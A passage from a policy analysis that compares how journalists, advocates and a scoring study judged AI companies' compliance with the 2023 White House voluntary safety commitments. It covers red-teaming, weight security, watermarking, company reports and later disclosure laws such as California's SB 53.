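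Meta and Microsoft could have cited the July 2023 scope clause in their defence, because it is doubtful that either had released its own model beyond the existing frontier by the anniversary. Neither company is reported to have done so. "Significant attention" is also vague enough that a company might claim it had considered the risk and decided its model was too weak to need a test.

The gap was probably wider than the article suggested. Wang and colleagues found public evidence of testing for every risk on the list for only OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves out Google and Amazon as well as Microsoft and Meta. Some of the others may have run the tests without publishing them, although commitment 1 also requires companies to disclose their red-teaming procedures.

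### Which subjects did the commitments omit?

MIT Technology Review said the eight commitments left out consumer protection, nonconsensual deepfakes, data and copyright, and the environmental impact of AI.

The commitments touch on some of these subjects, but in ways that suit the companies. Commitment 3 treats model weights as the companies' "core intellectual property", but no commitment mentions the intellectual property of the writers and artists whose work the companies used to train those models. Under Commitment 8, the companies are to develop AI that helps with climate change, but they don't have to report how much electricity and water AI uses. Administration officials drew up the terms in consultation with technology leaders, according to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a commentary on the announcement. This may help explain why the commitments leave out copyright, since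 several of the companies were facing lawsuits about it.

The companies promised to tell users about a model's limits and appropriate uses, but they did not promise to do anything for customers the model harmed, for example by giving dangerous medical advice.

The omission of nonconsensual deepfakes is the most surprising, because sexual images of real people were already a common harm from image generators. Commitment 5 would at best put a mark on such an image. That might help a voter who sees a fake speech, but it does little for a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her, since they may already know it is fake. Commitment 7 mentions protecting children but not adults. The 19th (2024), a news organisation that covers gender and politics, reported that more AI safety research resources tend to go to hypothetical threats than to visible harms such as image-based sexual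 abuse.

The White House partly filled this gap on 12 September 2024, when it announced separate voluntary commitments on sexual images. According to the White House (2024), these built on the 2023 commitments. There were three promises:

- Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages, would source their datasets responsibly and safeguard them from image-based sexual abuse.
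- The same group without Common Crawl would stress-test their models repeatedly to guard against producing such images.
- Those five companies would also remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

The promises are more specific than "protecting children", and they deal with how a model comes to produce such images. But only five of the 16 signatories made them. Anthropic was one of the five, although its models produced only text, while Stability AI, which makes image generators, was not. Google and Meta appear in the announcement for other work. Google had updated its search engine to combat nonconsensual images, and Meta had removed about 63,000 Instagram accounts for attempting financial sextortion (threatening to publish someone's intimate images unless they pay). Those steps may well have helped victims, but they did not commit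 either company to change how it trains image models.

The September promises had no penalties either, and the announcement did not assign anyone to check them.

### Who should judge the companies, and with what powers?

Some critics were more concerned about the lack of outside assessment and penalties than about which subjects the commitments covered. Within days of the announcement, Brandie Nonnecke complained to Tech Brew (2023) that the United States was still relying on voluntary measures while the European Union was about to pass a comprehensive law.

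Chris Painter works at METR, the research nonprofit that had evaluated one of Anthropic's models before release. He told Transformer that he didn't think anyone could rely only on voluntary testing "indefinitely", and that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth". He was not calling the existing tests useless. But METR could test Anthropic's model only because Anthropic let it, and a company that expected an embarrassing result could decline to invite outside testers.

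Commitment 1 requires companies to draw on "independent domain experts", so the commitments included some outside assessment. However, the company picks the experts, decides how much access and time they get, and can release the model whatever they find. An auditor would normally be more independent. In an undated post on what good commitments would look like, AI Lab Watch noted that no AI company had made any concrete commitment on using external auditors, for instance to assess a model's risks before release.

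On 1 August 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, responded to the anniversary article by Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, with a case for stronger powers. Its *Assessing Amazon's Call for 'Global Responsible AI Policies'* (2024) credits Amazon with useful steps such as watermarking images and publishing model cards, and accepts that companies should help design safety standards. But it argues that no company should be "the sole judge in its own case" of whether it has met them, because shareholders generally reward executives for raising dividends, not for living up to informal commitments.

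The group wanted independent evaluators to check the companies and the government to have the power to make a company fix an unsafe system. It also wanted financial consequences for companies that fell short of minimum standards. It thought two bills that a Senate committee had just approved could make objective evaluations available. Requiring large developers to use such evaluations would take another law, which the group had drafted.

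Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, went further in a statement on the senators' letter to OpenAI, saying that voluntary commitments "have not always been honored". He cited the staff allegations about rushed testing but didn't identify a commitment that OpenAI had broken. As with Stein-Perlman's charges, the loose wording of the commitments makes a breach hard to identify.

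David Evan Harris, who worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 17 September. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, Harris (2024) called voluntary self-regulation "a myth" and described the White House commitments as positive steps "but not enough". He attached MIT Technology Review's anniversary article as an appendix.

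Harris's main argument was that when one company tries to be responsible, a less responsible competitor takes its place. In 2018 Facebook decided to show people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok filled the gap, and Meta was still fighting to win back users with very similar videos.

The example shows why a company might abandon a costly promise, but it is not evidence that the signatories had abandoned theirs. Facebook also acted alone, whereas most of the leading American AI developers made the White House commitments together. That should reduce the fear of losing customers to a less careful rival, but some fear remains because a company can't easily tell whether its competitors are keeping their promises. AI Lab Watch suggested that companies could promise to do something costly if they were assured that all the other leading developers would do it too.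 That would also require a way to check whether the others had done it.

Harris also testified that trust and safety teams across the industry had "shrunk dramatically" in the previous two years. He did not connect this to commitment 7, in which the companies had promised to empower those teams. Wang and colleagues later found adequate public evidence of empowered teams at only two of the 16 signatories, Google and Inflection.

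He asked in particular for laws that would make AI companies liable when their products cause harm and require AI-generated content to carry provenance data that is hard to remove. Liability would address the missing consumer protection, and the provenance rule would turn part of commitment 5 into law. He warned senators that technology lobbyists tend to arrive late in the process and change every "shall" in a bill to "may".

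None of these proposals would work if Congress simply attached fines to the existing eight commitments, because a regulator would have to decide how much attention to self-replication is "significant", or whether a company had "prioritised" research on societal risks. The company could reasonably object that nobody had told it what standard it had to meet. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they have done under each commitment. These reports wouldn't give anyone the power to punish a company, but they would have made the anniversary reviews much easier to write.

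Later federal policy did not follow this advice on openness. The Trump administration's process for reviewing advanced models before release is also voluntary, and AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies would see the process's terms.

### The case for voluntary commitments

In MIT Technology Review's article, Rishi Bommasani asked whether the companies would have done the same things without the commitments. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI (2023) announced its bug bounty on 11 April 2023, more than three months before it promised the White House to have one, and *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* suggested at the time that the companies might already be following most of the terms. But Google (2023) presented the expansion of its bounty to AI as part of implementing the commitments. That is better evidence that the commitments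 had an effect than a programme that already existed, though it isn't proof, because Google had an obvious interest in showing the White House that it was keeping its word.

The commitments may have changed fairly little, but several people told Transformer that they were a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation. They were clearly quicker. The White House had signed up 15 companies by September 2023, while the European law that Nonnecke preferred did not enter into force until August 2024, and most of its requirements applied later.

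Wang and colleagues, who are otherwise quite critical, note that the flexibility of voluntary measures lets companies try different approaches, pursue aims other than minimising their legal risk, and use the same practices in countries with different laws. But flexible promises are also easy to keep badly, as the bug bounties showed.

The people who spoke to Transformer also thought that voluntary commitments let policymakers see how possible policies work in practice. For example, a legislator who wanted to require bug bounties could compare Anthropic's bounty for model safety with OpenAI's, which excluded model behaviour, and see which had found more serious problems. But this only works if the companies publish enough about their results, and mostly they didn't.

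Some supporters always saw the commitments as a route to regulation. The Center for AI Safety strongly supported them in July 2023, in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, and hoped they would set the stage for binding rules. The White House text calls the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The administration therefore agreed with Painter and Harris that voluntary promises were not enough, and it is a little unfair to criticise the commitments as if they were meant to be a complete policy.

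Shannon Kellogg, a vice president of public policy at Amazon, told the Washington AI Network that the commitments had "really served as a foundation" for work with policymakers, including governments abroad. Amazon stood to gain if governments kept building on voluntary terms, but there is evidence for his claim. The executive order, which was binding, included reporting requirements that overlapped with the commitments. In May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including nine of the White House signatories, made further voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit, and the voluntary promises on sexual images followed in September.

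## How do these accounts compare with one another and with later evidence?

The accounts differ most on bug bounties and the protection of model weights, but they rarely disagree about what a company did. Most of the disagreement arises because they covered different companies, relied on different evidence and applied stricter or looser standards.

The best later evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored all 16 signatories on what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13.3%.

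The White House has no column in the table below because it gave no verdict on individual commitments. Ben Buchanan's podcast remarks on watermarking and test reports came closest. The last two columns show the study's average scores for all 16 signatories and for the first seven, the companies MIT Technology Review graded.

| Commitment | What companies claimed | Magazine's grade | Main charge or doubt | Later score, all 16 | Later score, first seven |
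|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | In-house and outside testers | Good | Transformer: Microsoft and Meta don't appear to test for self-replication | 35% | 57% |
| 2. Information sharing | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum | More work is needed | Bommasani: a forum the companies fund may not be in the spirit of the promise | 53% | 75% |
| 3. Protecting model weights | Encryption and access controls | Good | No specific charge; senators asked OpenAI for details | 17% or 23% | 38% |
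| 4. Rewarding reports of flaws | Bug bounties that cover AI | More work is needed | Stein-Perlman: OpenAI's bounty excludes problems with its models | 34% | 71% |
| 5. Marking AI-made content | Watermarks and provenance records | Good | Bommasani: marking may not address the social problem | 92% | 100% |
| 6. Public reports on models | Model cards | More work is needed | Hickok: nothing on training data, incidents or energy use | 64% | 76% |
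| 7. Research on societal risks | Hundreds of papers | Very good | Harris: trust and safety teams have shrunk | 55% | 71% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Tools for biology and weather, and customers' projects | Very good | Heikkilä: no company has used AI to prevent cancer, though that is a high bar | 35% | 43% |

Wang and colleagues wrote that their findings largely agree with the magazine's. But for the first seven companies, commitments with lower grades had higher average scores. The three marked "more work is needed" averaged 74%, the three marked "good" 65%, and the two marked "very good" 57%.

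Some commitments were much easier to score well on than others, so this doesn't show that either review was wrong. Under commitment 6, every signatory earned the point for describing what its model can do, which companies are keen to do anyway, and all but Apple earned the point for listing inappropriate uses. Under commitment 8, no signatory earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, so in practice the maximum was 67%. Scores of 76% for public reports and 43% for society's greatest challenges therefore don't mean that the companies tried harder on public reports. Comparing companies on one commitment is safer than comparing commitments with each other.

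### Different companies, evidence and tests

#### Companies

The choice of companies strongly affects the results on bug bounties. The study awarded 11 points under commitment 4, of which ten went to the first seven companies and one to Adobe. The average was only 34% because the other eight companies scored nothing. It doesn't confirm the magazine's low grade, because the magazine graded only the first seven, which did fairly well in the study.

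The overall scores show the same pattern. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum predicts a company's score even better than the date it signed. The forum's six members averaged 74.4%, while the other ten signatories averaged 40.7%. Inflection, the only one of the first seven outside the forum, scored about 37%, below the September group's average.

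Membership in the forum earned a company two of the 30 points, under commitment 2, but this explains only about seven of the 34 percentage points in the gap. The forum's members are mostly large companies with well-known models and plenty of staff to write about them, which probably explains more of it.

#### Evidence

Heikkilä relied on replies companies sent her, Stein-Perlman's charge about bug bounties was based on the programmes' rules, and Wang and colleagues used only documents that companies had chosen to publish. Wang's team deliberately excluded leaks and journalism, so each company controlled its own score. This is fair to the companies, but it means the Washington Post's story about the rushed testing of GPT-4o could not affect OpenAI's score of 100% for red-teaming.

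Reviewers could also disagree about what a programme covered. The study gave OpenAI full marks on commitment 4 partly because the company had "expanded their bug bounty to include model issues", citing a 2023 OpenAI source. That reason appears to be mistaken, given the exclusions that Stein-Perlman complained about. The mark is still defensible because the indicator requires only that a company's bounty include its AI systems, but the 100% is not evidence that OpenAI paid for jailbreaks.

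#### Tests

The reviewers also disagreed about how much a company had to do. For red-teaming, the easiest test is whether a company did any. Cohere earned the study's point for external red-teaming by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. A harder test is whether the red-teaming covered every risk listed in the White House text. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed this harder test in the study. Transformer based its accusation against Microsoft and Meta on the same list of risks.

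Bommasani sets the hardest test, which is whether the work made anything safer. Nobody has applied it to all the signatories, and the companies have published too little for anyone to do so.

Even the easiest test requires some judgement. Salesforce had reported two external red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether they were structured enough to count as a detailed programme. Two exercises of unknown quality should arguably count for at least as much as attendance at one event. Decisions like this can easily change individual scores, so small differences between companies don't mean much.

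#### Dates

Some of the study's evidence is also too late to show what the companies had done by the first anniversary. The study scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. For OpenAI that was o1, whose full report came out in December 2024, and for Amazon it was Nova, which the company still called "recently announced" in January 2025.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the study's point for sharing information with government, based on their late August 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Under the study's rules, probably no company would have earned it on the July anniversary.

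### How can the security of model weights be "good" and score 17%?

The accounts differ most on commitment 3, which the magazine graded "good" in July 2024. The study looked for three measures at each company: secure storage of model weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access limited to staff who need it. Together, the 16 companies earned only eight of 48 possible points, or 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Inflection, scored zero.

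The study also gives an average of 22.9%, which is higher only because of how Palantir was scored. Wang and colleagues gave Palantir all three points by default in their detailed scores, because it doesn't develop frontier models, but their abstract counts it among the companies that scored zero. The 17% figure is better, since Palantir hadn't shown that it protected any weights. Leaving Palantir out would give 18%.

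Part of the contrast disappears when one compares the same companies. All eight points went to five of the six companies that had replied to the magazine: two each to Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and one each to Amazon and Google. The six averaged 44%, which is still not very good but much better than 17%.

Most of what remains is explained by how the study treated silence. A company scored zero if it had no security measures, but also if it had excellent ones and hadn't published them. Several companies lost points because they had described something close to the required measure, but not the measure itself:

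- IBM and Nvidia sell relevant security services to their customers, but did not clearly disclose that they use them to protect their own models.
- Cohere limited access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who needed it, but did not mention model weights.
- Meta stated that it intended to detect insider threats, without evidence that it had started.
- Anthropic described its tools for managing access, but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights.

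The point about Anthropic seems harsh, because the company's own page on its commitments described a check on each user's access to its models, which presumably restricts access to the weights too.

Meta scored zero on Commitment 3, which protects only "proprietary and unreleased" weights. The commitment therefore matters for a Llama model before Meta releases the weights, but hardly at all afterwards. The study made an allowance for Palantir because the commitment didn't suit its business, and a partial allowance for Meta was also worth considering.

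Two emails to the Brennan Center in January 2025 show how much a score can depend on what a company chooses to write down. Amazon's email (Schrantz, 2025) didn't mention model weights. Inflection replied on 16 January, just over two weeks after the study's cut-off, that it encrypts its weights in storage and in transit, and that only authorised staff who have passed additional background checks can handle them.

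If the study had accepted those two sentences, Inflection would probably have earned two of the three points without any change to its security. Its score would have risen from 0% to 67%, the same as OpenAI's.

The magazine's "good" and the study's 17% can both accurately describe what each reviewer saw. But neither shows that the weights were safe, because the magazine had to rely on what the companies said and the study had no access to unpublished measures.

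Wang and colleagues point out that each of the three measures has been publicly reported by at least one company, so the need for secrecy only partly excuses the other companies' silence.

### Watermarking scored well partly because many companies had nothing to mark

Watermarking has the highest average score in the study, at 92%, but half the signatories had no flagship model that produced images or audio. Wang and colleagues gave those companies full marks by default. For the eight companies with such models, the average was about 84%, still higher than for any other commitment.

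Apple accounts for most of the missing points. It had said it would label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the study found no evidence that Apple had done so by the end of 2024, and gave it zero. The magazine's assessment of "good" is therefore reasonably accurate for the companies it covered, at least on whether they had built the technology. The study didn't measure how often a watermark survives editing either.

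### What happened to the companies' own reporting?

#### The replies to the Brennan Center

The Brennan Center requested replies in December 2024 and published those from seven of the 16 signatories. Google, Inflection, OpenAI and Palantir answered commitment by commitment, while Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI did not. It published none from the other nine, which include Anthropic and Apple.

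The replies are most useful for checking the study's scores, and OpenAI's reply casts doubt on one of them. The study gave every member of the Frontier Model Forum a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. But OpenAI described a working group that was meant to create a way for laboratories to warn each other confidentially about dangerous capabilities. It wrote that this mechanism "will aim to" do so, which suggests that it wasn't yet working in January 2025. The point therefore looks generous, although the forum may have shared information about risks in other ways.

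The second doubt concerns OpenAI's published reports on its models. OpenAI told the Brennan Center that it aims to use these reports to cover limits in performance that affect how people should use a model. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI no point for limitations because its report on o1 covered a number of safety challenges but did not describe the model's limits comprehensively. Both sides relied on the same kind of public document but disagreed about how complete it had to be. The White House text uses the phrase "significant limitations", which doesn't settle how complete a report must be.

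The Brennan Center asked about the White House commitments but does not appear to have published a verdict on them. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (13 February 2025) rates only the elections accord that 27 companies signed in Munich a year earlier.

Its findings are still relevant because the accord also consisted of eight voluntary promises with no reporting requirement. Companies had three opportunities to report: a senator's letter, the accord's website and the centre's request. Only 12 of the 27 companies answered the centre. Across all three, companies that responded addressed about two-thirds of the eight promises on average. This is a poor result, especially as one of the promises was to be transparent with the public.

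The Brennan Center accepted what companies told it without checking, so its ratings have the same weakness as the magazine's grades. But when a promise didn't apply to a company's business, it marked the company "not applicable", which is better than giving it full marks, as the study did. The same approach would have lowered the study's average for watermarking from 92% to about 84%.

#### OpenAI's update of February 2025

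OpenAI's next public account, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, leaves out the White House commitments. The company prepared it for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, so it reasonably covers the pledges made at the earlier summits in Bletchley and Seoul. A reader looking for progress on the eight White House commitments would have to work out which parts were relevant.

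The update covers red-teaming, bug bounties, provenance records and reports on models, much of which had already appeared in OpenAI's reply to the Brennan Center a few weeks earlier. It also confirms that the American and British AI safety institutes had evaluated o1's capabilities, which is stronger evidence of cooperation with governments than an agreement to give them access.

OpenAI reports significant investments in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect model weights, which is almost exactly the wording of commitment 3. Wang and colleagues had found no evidence that OpenAI had a programme to detect insider threats, and the update doesn't describe one.

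#### Anthropic's page on its commitments

Wang and colleagues recommended Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments as an example to other companies because it connected the company's pledges to its actions. The page did this for the G7 and Seoul pledges, but not really for the White House commitments they were studying. In the November 2024 version, those commitments appeared only in the closing list, not in the labels on each section. Anthropic reportedly removed them from the page in early 2025.

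Anthropic followed the same pattern when it updated the page on 28 August 2025, labelling most of the work on safety and security with the G7 code and the Seoul pledges. By 23 July 2026, it had added labels for newer pledges, including one from New Delhi. One label in that version names the White House, but it refers to the September 2024 promises on sexual images.

It is unclear whether Anthropic ever restored the 2023 commitments to its closing list. Doing so would show that the company still recognised them, but readers would have to match each promise to the evidence themselves.

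Some practices described on the July 2026 page go further than the commitments did. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its systems every three to six months, and outside parties review it. Commitment 6 was only to publish a report with each significant new model, and it doesn't mention outside review.

The page also shows that Claude, which produced only text in 2024, now has a voice, and the watermarking commitment (commitment 5) covers audio. Anthropic doesn't mention a watermark for the voice. It says only that it is following the technology and preparing to comply with applicable laws. This is probably not a breach, since the White House text exempts the default voices of AI assistants. But because products change in this way, a company's 2024 report can't settle whether it is keeping a commitment in 2026.

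### Which laws now require similar disclosures?

In the United States, the closest legal equivalent is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They can withhold some details for security or commercial reasons, but they may not make false statements about catastrophic risk. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. Anthropic says it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with the law. SB 53 overlaps with commitments 1,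 3 and 6, but it does not require bug bounties, watermarks or research on bias, and its revenue threshold probably exempts small signatories such as Inflection from the strictest duties. In the European Union, the AI Act has since August 2025 required companies that place new general-purpose models on the market to publish a summary of their training data, which was one of the items on Hickok's list.
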